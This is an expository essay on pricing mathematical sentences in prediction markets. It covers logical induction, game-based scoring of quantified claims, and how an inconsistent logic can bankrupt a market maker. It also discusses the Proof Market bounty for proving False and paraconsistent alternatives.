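Calculations and observations can settle some bets without a theory. Pallavi Sudhir's post starts with two simple kinds:

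- A verifiable claim, such as "this program eventually stops", pays $1 when someone observes that it is true.
- A falsifiable claim, such as "this program never stops", pays $1 immediately, and the holder must return the dollar if the claim turns out to be false.

Someone who buys a share in the falsifiable claim for 70 cents receives $1 and is 30 cents ahead as long as the program keeps running. She is in the same position as someone who has sold the verifiable claim short for 30 cents.

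Many mathematical claims are neither verifiable nor falsifiable in this sense. One example is the claim that some row in an infinite grid of black and white squares is entirely black. Nobody can verify or refute it by looking at finitely many squares, because a row that has been black so far may contain a white square further along, and there are always more rows to check.

An obvious attempt is to look at a larger square window every day. On day t, the holder has $1 if one of the first t rows is black in all of its first t columns. Otherwise, she has nothing. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a counterexample. Color each row black up to the column with the row's own number, and white after that:

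| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | black | white | white | white |
| Row 2 | black | black | white | white |
| Row 3 | black | black | black | white |
| Row 4 | black | black | black | black |

On day 4, row 4 is black across the whole window, so the holder has $1. On day 5, row 4 has a white square, but row 5 is black across the window. She keeps the dollar forever, even though every row eventually turns white.

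A cleverer scheme would not solve the problem in general. Logicians classify such claims by the number of alternating "some" and "every" terms at the front. The claim that some row of the grid is black in every column has two. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no program can compute daily payments for all sentences with four such terms if the holder's money must approach $1 when the sentence is true and zero when it is false.

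If a scheme worked, a sentence would be true exactly when, for every margin, there is some day after which every payment is within that margin of $1. This condition has only three alternating quantifiers (every, some, every), so a program could translate any sentence with four alternating quantifiers into an equivalent one with three. A theorem that goes back to Alfred Tarski's work on truth in arithmetic rules out such a translation. The same argument applies to schemes that score a forecaster's probability, for example by paying ln p if the sentence is true and ln(1 − p) if it is false.

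A small change to the argument shows that payment schemes fail even for claims like the one about the grid. Under a working scheme, the payments on a sentence can only settle at zero or $1, so the sentence is true exactly when, for every day, some later day has a payment above 50 cents. The scheme would therefore translate every "some, every" sentence into an "every, some" sentence, which no program can do in general.

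### Choosing rows and columns

Pallavi Sudhir's replacement treats his exchange rules for "some" and "every" as a game. The holder of a share chooses for "some", and its issuer, the trader on the other side of the bet, chooses for "every". For the grid, the holder first chooses how many rows to include, and the issuer then chooses how many columns. The holder wins if any chosen row is black in every chosen column.

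Having the holder choose rows before the issuer chooses columns fixes the problem in the counterexample. If the holder chooses the first 100 rows, the issuer can choose 101 columns, so that every row in the window has a white square. In a grid where row 7 is entirely black, the holder can include that row and win whatever the issuer does.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call a sentence constructively true if some program can win the game for someone holding its shares against every opposing program. Their proof that the price of such a sentence tends to $1 resembles the arguments for logical induction. At the equilibrium price, the traders together buy as many shares in a sentence as in its negation. The market maker then answers each side's moves with the other side's, so it wins as many games as it loses and no trader can exploit it.

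Suppose the price of a constructively true sentence were below 95 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a share on each of these days, use the winning program and gain more than 5 cents every time, so she would exploit the market. Her program can be slow, because the rules let a player pass while still computing. But the issuer has to move eventually, because an issuer who could pass forever would never have to pay.

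The results differ from those of logical induction in both directions. Suppose C is true. C states that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction, so the issuer has to name numbers that might encode one. A calculation shows that none of them does, and the holder collects $1 without making a move. The price of C therefore tends to $1, whereas in a logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic it converges to less than $1.

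Let H be the claim that for every program there is a number n such that, if the program ever stops, it stops within n steps. H is easy to prove. If the program stops, let n be the number of steps it takes, and otherwise any number will do. But to win the game, the holder has to name a large enough n for whatever program the issuer picks. A program that could always do this would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it.

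| Sentence | Logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic | Market with games |
|---|---|---|
| C, if true | Price settles between 0 and $1 | Price tends to $1 |
| H | Price tends to $1 | Price converges, limit unknown |

The easy proof of H assumes that every program either stops or doesn't, which an intuitionist would not accept without a way to tell whether a given program stops. H isn't constructively false either, because once the issuer has settled on a program, some holder has the correct n written into her own program. The theorem therefore doesn't determine the limiting price.

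Pallavi Sudhir accepts that prices mean something different in his market. For the grid, the price reflects the chance that somebody will find a row in which nobody else will find a white square. The price should be lower if such a row is hard to find. With real money, the cost of searching would also affect the price, and one side's search may be much more expensive than the other's. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest letting traders buy playing programs in a separate market. Adding the cost of a program to the price of the sentence would then give an estimate of the sentence's probability.

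The result about games concerns prices only in the limit, with no theorem about how quickly they become reasonable. Logical induction, by contrast, gives good prices to whole families of sentences long before the proofs are found.

### Money that may have to go back

The published theorem assumes that each player chooses only once. If the first black row is number 1,001 and the holder includes only 1,000 rows, she loses permanently, even though the sentence is true. Pallavi Sudhir's original idea was to let both players keep adding rows and columns. The holder could then correct her mistake, but her winnings would never be final.

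Pallavi Sudhir's post describes a share whose value runs $1, $0, $1, $1, $0, $1 and so on. The holder may have a dollar today and have to return it tomorrow, when the issuer adds a column with a white square. In an ordinary prediction market, the market maker can look at a trader's cash to check whether she can afford an order. That check is unreliable here because she may have to return some of the cash later.

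The simplest precaution is to make her set aside every dollar she might have to return. If the sentence is true and she has found the black row, she will never have to return the dollar, but she can never spend it either. If the market maker lets her spend it, she may be unable to repay it after losing a later round. A budget rule in these markets is also meant to give more influence to traders whose strategies earn money. That requires a way to decide how much a trader has earned when the payments keep changing. Pallavi Sudhir adopted games with a single round of choices to avoid this problem, and has not solved it for games that continue.

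## What happens if the logic itself is inconsistent

Bunthut objected to Demski's credit rule partly out of worry that the market maker would go bankrupt if the logic turned out to be inconsistent. The earlier result that a proof cannot make a trader insolvent doesn't rule this out, because it holds only while at least one plausible world remains. Peano arithmetic can't rule it out either, because it can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Mathematicians have trusted inconsistent axioms before. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege that the axioms Frege had based arithmetic on led to a contradiction.

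### From one contradiction to every sentence

In classical logic, an inconsistent theory, which proves both A and not-A for some sentence A, also proves every other sentence, including "1 + 1 = 3".

1. A is a theorem, so "A or B" is a theorem too, because an "or" sentence needs only one true part.
2. Not-A is also a theorem, which rules out the first part of "A or B".
3. B is therefore a theorem.

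The same steps prove not-B. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. It also holds in intuitionistic logic, so giving up the law of excluded middle does not prevent it.

The market maker's truth table gives the same result. A sentence follows from the published list if it is true in every row that agrees with the list. If the list contains both A and not-A, no row agrees with it, so every sentence follows because there is no agreeing row in which it could be false.

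The contradiction may be hard to find. Suppose that on day n the deductive process publishes the theorems whose shortest proofs have n characters, and the shortest proof of a contradiction has a million characters. The market could look normal for most of the first million days. Soon after that, the process would have published every short sentence along with its negation.

### Paying a dollar for every proof

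Suppose the market maker pays $1 on a share whenever its sentence appears on the list, and has sold 1,000 pairs of shares in A and not-A for $1 a pair. The $1,000 it collected is enough if only one of the two sentences ever appears, but it owes $2,000 if both do. By the principle of explosion, a contradiction lets the logic prove every sentence, so the same shortfall occurs on every other question on which the market maker has sold pairs.

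The market maker runs short because it collected only enough for one payout on each pair of opposing shares. It could pay both if short sellers had covered each share separately. Suppose A costs 60 cents and not-A costs 40. The buyer of a share in A pays 60 cents and a short seller adds 40, while the buyer of a share in not-A pays 40 cents and a short seller adds 60, so each share is backed by a full dollar.

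| | Pairs sold for $1 | Each share covered separately |
|---|---|---|
| Money held for 1,000 pairs | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Owed to buyers if only A is on the list | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Owed to buyers if A and not-A are both on the list | $2,000 | $2,000 |

In the second market, the short sellers lose all their collateral if both sentences appear, but the market maker can pay everyone.

In *Market Logic I*, Demski requires a dollar of collateral for each share sold short. The rule doesn't involve negation, so contradictions between goods can't break it. If the market lists A and not-A as separate goods and someone outside the market fixes both at $1, the collateral covers both.

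The contradiction causes a different problem if not-A is defined as a contract worth $1 minus the value of A. Fixing not-A at $1 would then mean fixing A at zero. Once an outside authority has fixed A at $1, the market maker must keep that price forever, so it would have to refuse an instruction to fix not-A at $1. It would stay solvent but could no longer follow the official list.

### Credit when no plausible world remains

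Demski's credit rule can cause losses before the last plausible world disappears. For example, the trader who started with $30 has $100 after selling 100 shares in not-A at 70 cents. Once the process has published A, she can spend the full $100 and sell more shares in not-A without setting anything aside.

Suppose she sells another 900 shares at 5 cents each before the price reaches zero, which brings in $45. Then the process publishes not-A. She owes $1,000 on her thousand shares but has at most $145. If the market maker guaranteed those shares, it must pay the remaining $855 or more.

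The market maker now has to recalculate each trader's worst-case value, but no plausible worlds are left. Mathematicians normally define the minimum over an empty set as infinity, since the set has no member below any given number. For example, no remaining world leaves a trader with less than $1 billion. Read literally, the rule gives every trader unlimited credit, including those with no money.

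Bunthut and Demski did not work through this case, but it follows directly from the rule. A market maker could add a clause that stops all trading when no plausible world remains. The clause would prevent new loans, but the $855 would still be missing.

### Free shares that turn into dollars

An exchange that converts shares can lose its money even faster. Under the rules in *Are mathematicians just not trying hard enough?*, a trader who can prove both A and not-A can take these steps:

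1. She takes a free share in False.
2. She exchanges it for a share in "A and not-A", which is equivalent to False.
3. She uses her two proofs to exchange that for a share in True, and redeems it for $1.

She has spent nothing and can start again immediately. Nobody needs to have bet against her, because the dollar comes from the exchange. If the exchange keeps all its money in one account, she can also take the money it holds for bets on elections and other events unrelated to mathematics.

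A commenter asked DaemonicSigil what would happen if someone set up a market on an inconsistent set of axioms, and whether the damage would stay within that market. DaemonicSigil answered that the root system, the logic the exchange uses to check conversions, has to be consistent, or traders could pump money out of the exchange. Other systems can be inconsistent, as long as traders encode them as statements inside the root system.

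Let T be an inconsistent theory and S a sentence. Traders bet on "T proves S" rather than on S itself. "T proves S" means that a program that searches through all proofs in T eventually finds a proof of S. Traders can also bet on "T proves not-S". Neither statement is the negation of the other, so the root system can contain both without contradiction.

Suppose the exchange creates 1,000 pairs of shares in "T proves S" and "T does not prove S", and another 1,000 pairs for not-S. At $1 a pair, it collects $2,000. Since T proves everything, the 1,000 shares in "T proves S" and the 1,000 in "T proves not-S" all pay $1, and the exchange owes exactly $2,000.

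Traders who believed that T was consistent bear the loss. One of them might create a pair of each kind for $2, then sell "T proves S" for 60 cents and "T proves not-S" for 50. Her two remaining shares cost her a net 90 cents. If T were consistent, it would fail to prove at least one of the two sentences, so she would get back at least $1. Because T is inconsistent, it proves both, and she gets nothing.

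Another commenter suggested treating the axioms of a theory as an ordinary sentence, Z. If Z contradicts itself, the root system can prove not-Z, so shares in Z become worthless and shares in not-Z pay $1. This works directly only if the theory has finitely many axioms. ZFC, the standard set theory, has infinitely many, although any single proof uses only finitely many.

Traders can't usefully insure themselves against a contradiction in the root system by buying shares on the same exchange. A share in "the root system is inconsistent" would pay out exactly when anyone could empty the exchange's account.

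### A bounty for proving False

A website called Proof Market faced this risk with real money at stake. Hirai (2017) describes in *Blockchains* how he created the site for users of Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Users posted theorems, sometimes with a bounty in Bitcoin, and others submitted proofs. Hirai offered 0.999 bitcoin for a proof of False.

Someone claimed the bounty in January 2014 without finding a contradiction in Coq's logic. The winning submission defined a new object, also called False, that was trivial to prove, and then proved it. The site accepted the submission because the theorem had the right name. Hirai paid the bounty and closed the site.

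He had promised a fixed amount for one proof, so he lost only the bounty. On an exchange that redeemed every share in a proved sentence, the same trick would have kept working until the exchange ran out of money.

Proof checkers can also contain errors. *A proof of false in Coq* exploits a bug in a command that speeds up calculations. The command failed on data types defined by more than 255 alternatives, which made it possible to prove False. Coq's developers fixed the bug in version 8.4.6. An exchange therefore needs consistent axioms, a correct proof checker, and correct code for deciding whether a proof matches the sentence that people bet on.

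### Logical induction without plausible worlds

In logical induction, a contradiction removes the standard that prices have to meet, though it bankrupts nobody, because the algorithm never pays anyone. A trader exploits the market only if its net worth in plausible worlds has no upper bound. If the last plausible world disappears on day 1,000, only the first 999 days count. On each of those days the trader holds shares in finitely many sentences, so its net worth can take only finitely many values, and the largest is an upper bound. No trader can then exploit the market, whatever the prices are.

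If a theory is inconsistent, no trader can exploit the market, whatever its prices, so any prices satisfy the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues mention this in an appendix, where they consider adding assumptions that might make a theory inconsistent.

For example, the price of A could jump between 10 and 90 cents every day forever. A trader who buys low and sells high would gain 80 cents in cash each round, but these gains never count under the definition, because no plausible world exists in which to measure them. They do count under Demski's definition, because it uses a trader's actual wealth. However, if the market also sets the price of every published sentence to $1, as in his version with overnight closing, all sentences eventually cost $1, so the prices are stable but uninformative.

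If the logic is inconsistent, every computable sequence of prices counts as a logical inductor, so the theorem that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process holds only trivially.

The paper does not specify what Budgeter, the procedure that caps traders' losses, should do when no plausible world remains. Budgeter multiplies each order by the smallest of several factors, one for each plausible world, and an empty set has no smallest factor. The natural choice is 1, which leaves the order unchanged and preserves the paper's lemma that Budgeter does not change the orders of a trader whose total has always stayed above −b in plausible worlds. But with a factor of 1, every copy that is still trading can lose any amount from that day on, so one trader's losses could offset another's gains forever.

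The algorithm's market maker still limits the merged trader's gains to $1, even if every sentence in the language eventually pays. The limit covers every assignment of true and false to the sentences, including those in which A and not-A are both true.

This limit applies to the merged trader's overall gain, in which one trader's losses offset another's gains. If the orders came from separate people, the market maker would have to collect from the losers. Suppose one person buys 1,000 shares in A and another buys 1,000 in not-A, and a third sells them these shares for $1,010 in total. The orders cancel, so the market maker has no position. The third person seems to have made $10 without risk, but when both sentences appear on the list, she owes $2,000 and has only $1,010. Bunthut's warning therefore applies to a market maker that guarantees people's debts, but not to one that only searches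 for prices.

### Closing both bets with the first proof

A market maker can protect itself by treating A and not-A as two sides of one bet, which closes when either is proved. If it has sold 1,000 pairs of shares for $1,000 and a proof of A arrives first, it pays $1,000 to holders of A, and shares in not-A become worthless. If a proof of not-A arrives the next day, the market maker owes nothing more because the bet is already closed. It has to recognize that "not-A" is the negation of "A", but it doesn't need a consistent theory.

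A market can stay solvent and still produce a meaningless result. If not-A costs 5 cents and only one trader knows about the contradiction, she can buy 1,000 shares for $50, submit her proof of not-A first and collect $1,000. The price of A then reflects which proof people expect to be submitted first.

Traders in this market also can't complete an arbitrage before settlement. A trader who buys A and not-A for 90 cents has to wait for a proof before she gets her dollar. The market maker could safely redeem complete pairs early, because it holds $1 for each pair.

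The market maker couldn't safely do the same for links between different questions. Suppose "A or B" is on the list, A costs 20 cents and B costs 30. Under the worst-case rule, a trader who holds both shares could borrow $1 against them. But if the theory is inconsistent, both bets may be closed by proofs of not-A and not-B before either A or B is proved. Neither share would then pay, and the market maker would lose the dollar it had lent. To stay solvent whatever the theory proves, it has to leave the gap between the 50-cent price and $1 uncorrected until the bets are settled.

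### Learning which theories to trust

Logical induction can help a reasoner judge whether theories other than its own are consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove three theorems about this, all of which assume that the market's underlying theory, such as Peano arithmetic, is consistent and can represent computer programs.

A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic can price sentences about that theory's own consistency. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and let the sentence for day n be "no proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic has f(n) or fewer symbols". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the price of this sentence on day n tends to $1 as n grows. Each sentence is then a theorem, since checking all proofs up to that length would confirm it. The sentences can also be generated quickly, and a logical inductor learns to price any quickly generated sequence of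 theorems near $1.

This is weaker than trusting the theory without limit, since the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" stays below $1 even in the limit.

The second theorem extends the result to any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. If ZFC is consistent, a market based on Peano arithmetic can thus come to trust ZFC for proofs of any given length, even though ZFC is much stronger than Peano arithmetic.

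Garrabrant and colleagues note that these two results alone are unimpressive, because a program that trusted every theory until someone found a contradiction would satisfy both. Their third theorem is harder to satisfy. If a fast method generates a sequence of inconsistent theories, the day-n price of "theory n is inconsistent" tends to $1 as n increases, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

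Suppose a fast algorithm generates a series of programs that all eventually stop, but only after an enormous number of steps. Let theory n be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "program n never stops". Peano arithmetic can prove that each program stops, by following its steps to the end, so every theory in the series is inconsistent. A logical inductor learns to give later theories a low probability of being consistent before anyone could finish running the programs.

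The third theorem is about long series, so it doesn't guarantee an early warning about any one theory. A logical inductor could price the consistency of a particular inconsistent theory at 99 cents until a proof of the contradiction arrives. The theorems also don't help test the market's own foundation, because they assume that foundation is consistent. If Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, a market based on it will satisfy the criterion at any price for a share in "Peano arithmetic is consistent".

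### Traders who never run out of money

Hobson proposed replacing the theorem prover with trading programs that have unlimited money, and asked what would happen if their axioms were inconsistent. One program would buy A at any price below $1, another would buy not-A, and a third would push the two prices toward a sum of $1. Would prices converge, and could the other traders make unlimited profits?

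Mark Xu thought the market would fail because the programs would keep trading at every price. Infinite purchases could instead be allowed to cancel infinite sales, but they would cancel at every price between zero and $1, so any of those prices would work. Another reply noted that unlimited money is a problem even without contradictions, because the theorem that guarantees a fixed point requires orders of limited size.

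Traders who contradict each other can still produce a definite price if their money is limited. In Demski's market, Alice's 70 cents and Bob's 30 cents led to a price of 70 cents, and $700 and $300 would lead to the same price. But if both have infinite money, the ratio between their amounts is undefined, so there is no definite price.

Hobson also asked whether simple facts of arithmetic would keep a high price in a consistent market if someone added a program that had unlimited money and was convinced that Fermat's last theorem is false. If they did, such a market might be a way to reason about false mathematical claims. The replies do not settle the question.

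### Limiting what a proof can earn

Alex Appel has studied a variant of logical induction that limits how much a trader can bet. Normally, once a proof of A is published, traders can bet any amount on A without risk, so the price goes to $1. If their bets are capped, traders betting against A may outweigh them. A reasoner that uses these prices as its beliefs may then still doubt A after seeing a proof of it.

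Appel used the cap to block an argument about an agent deciding whether to cross a bridge. The argument refers to its own proof to conclude that the bridge will explode if the agent crosses. It depends on the premise that the agent would believe this conclusion if a proof of it appeared. Under the cap, this premise can be false, so the argument fails and the agent can cross.

A cap on each trader's winnings could also limit the damage from a contradiction, but only if it covers all sentences together. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a trader limited to $10 per sentence could still win $10 on each of a million sentences. If the limit were $5 on the first sentence and halved with each sentence after that, she could never win more than $10 in total. But proofs of later sentences would then have almost no influence on prices, even if the theory is consistent.

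### Contradictory assumptions

People often reason from assumptions that may turn out to be contradictory, and ordinary conditional probability is of little use for this. The conditional price of B given A is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of A. This ratio is undefined when the price of A is zero. In that case, Garrabrant and colleagues set the conditional price to $1 for every sentence B, and suggest that readers may justify this by the principle of explosion.

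Appel's *Counterfactual Induction* tries to use proof length to distinguish between the consequences of contradictory assumptions. In the first version, the value of a proposition B is the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from the assumptions and B together, divided by the length of the shortest such proof from the assumptions alone. If the shortest proof from the assumptions alone takes 1,000 symbols and adding B reduces this to 50, B is worth 5 cents. If adding B doesn't shorten the proof, B is worth $1.

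This definition runs into trouble if B has nothing to do with the assumptions. Neither B nor not-B makes the contradiction any easier to find, so both are worth $1. The revised version treats proof length as an upper limit on the value of a sentence, and adds further conditions:

- The values of B and not-B must add up to $1.
- Sentences that truth tables show to be equivalent under the assumptions must have the same value.
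- An "or" sentence can't be worth more than its two parts together.

Appel was not able to show that values meeting all the conditions always exist. The third condition was the difficult one.

Even if the values exist, they may not be probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events will happen and each is worth 50 cents, which the conditions allow. Probabilities for the four events add up to 1, so a market that used probabilities as prices would sell one share in each event for a total of $1. Those shares are worth $2 by Appel's values, so a trader could exploit the market by buying them repeatedly. *Counterfactual Induction* therefore allows prices that are not probabilities.

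The method also does not work for assumptions that truth tables alone can refute, such as A together with not-A, as Appel agreed in the discussion under the post. It is meant for contradictions that take a longer argument to find.

### Worlds where A and not-A are both true

A more radical remedy is to use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not prove every sentence, and to admit worlds where a sentence A and its negation are both true. In such a world, shares in A and not-A each pay $1.

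Prices of 80 cents for A and 50 cents for not-A contradict each other in classical logic, because a trader could sell both for $1.30 and owe only $1. They are coherent if worlds where both sentences are true have a probability of 0.3:

| World | Probability | Share in A | Share in not-A | Gain from selling both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A true | 0.5 | $1 | 0 | 30¢ |
| Only not-A true | 0.2 | 0 | $1 | 30¢ |
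| Both true | 0.3 | $1 | $1 | −70¢ |

A is true with probability 0.5 + 0.3, or 0.8, and not-A with probability 0.2 + 0.3, or 0.5. These match the prices, so any combination of trades in the two shares has an expected gain of zero. No combination can therefore make money in all three worlds. If at least one of the two sentences is true in every world, the prices satisfy

P(A) + P(not-A) = 1 + P(A and not-A).

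The excess over $1 is thus the price of a share in "A and not-A", which an exchange using this logic could no longer give away.

Traders would still correct a combined price below $1, because a pair pays at least $1 in every world, but they could not safely correct one above $1. In the intuitionistic market, they could safely correct a combined price above $1 but not one below it, because a pair there might never pay anything.

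Coherent prices alone would not keep the market maker solvent. If it sold 1,000 pairs at $1.30, it would collect $1,300. It would keep $300 if only one sentence turned out to be true, but owe $2,000 if both did. Demski's credit rule would prevent this loss, because the worst case for someone who has sold a pair is now a debt of $2. The rule would then require as much collateral as the one that ignores logical links, however unlikely the contradiction is.

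With a paraconsistent logic, there would always be a plausible world left, so the credit rule would never take a minimum over an empty set. But such a logic has to drop at least one step in the proof that a contradiction implies everything. The simplest versions drop the step from "A or B" and not-A to B, because a world where A is both true and false and B is only false satisfies both premises. A trader holding shares in B would therefore get no credit for them when the process published "A or B" and not-A, even if the theory had never produced a contradiction.
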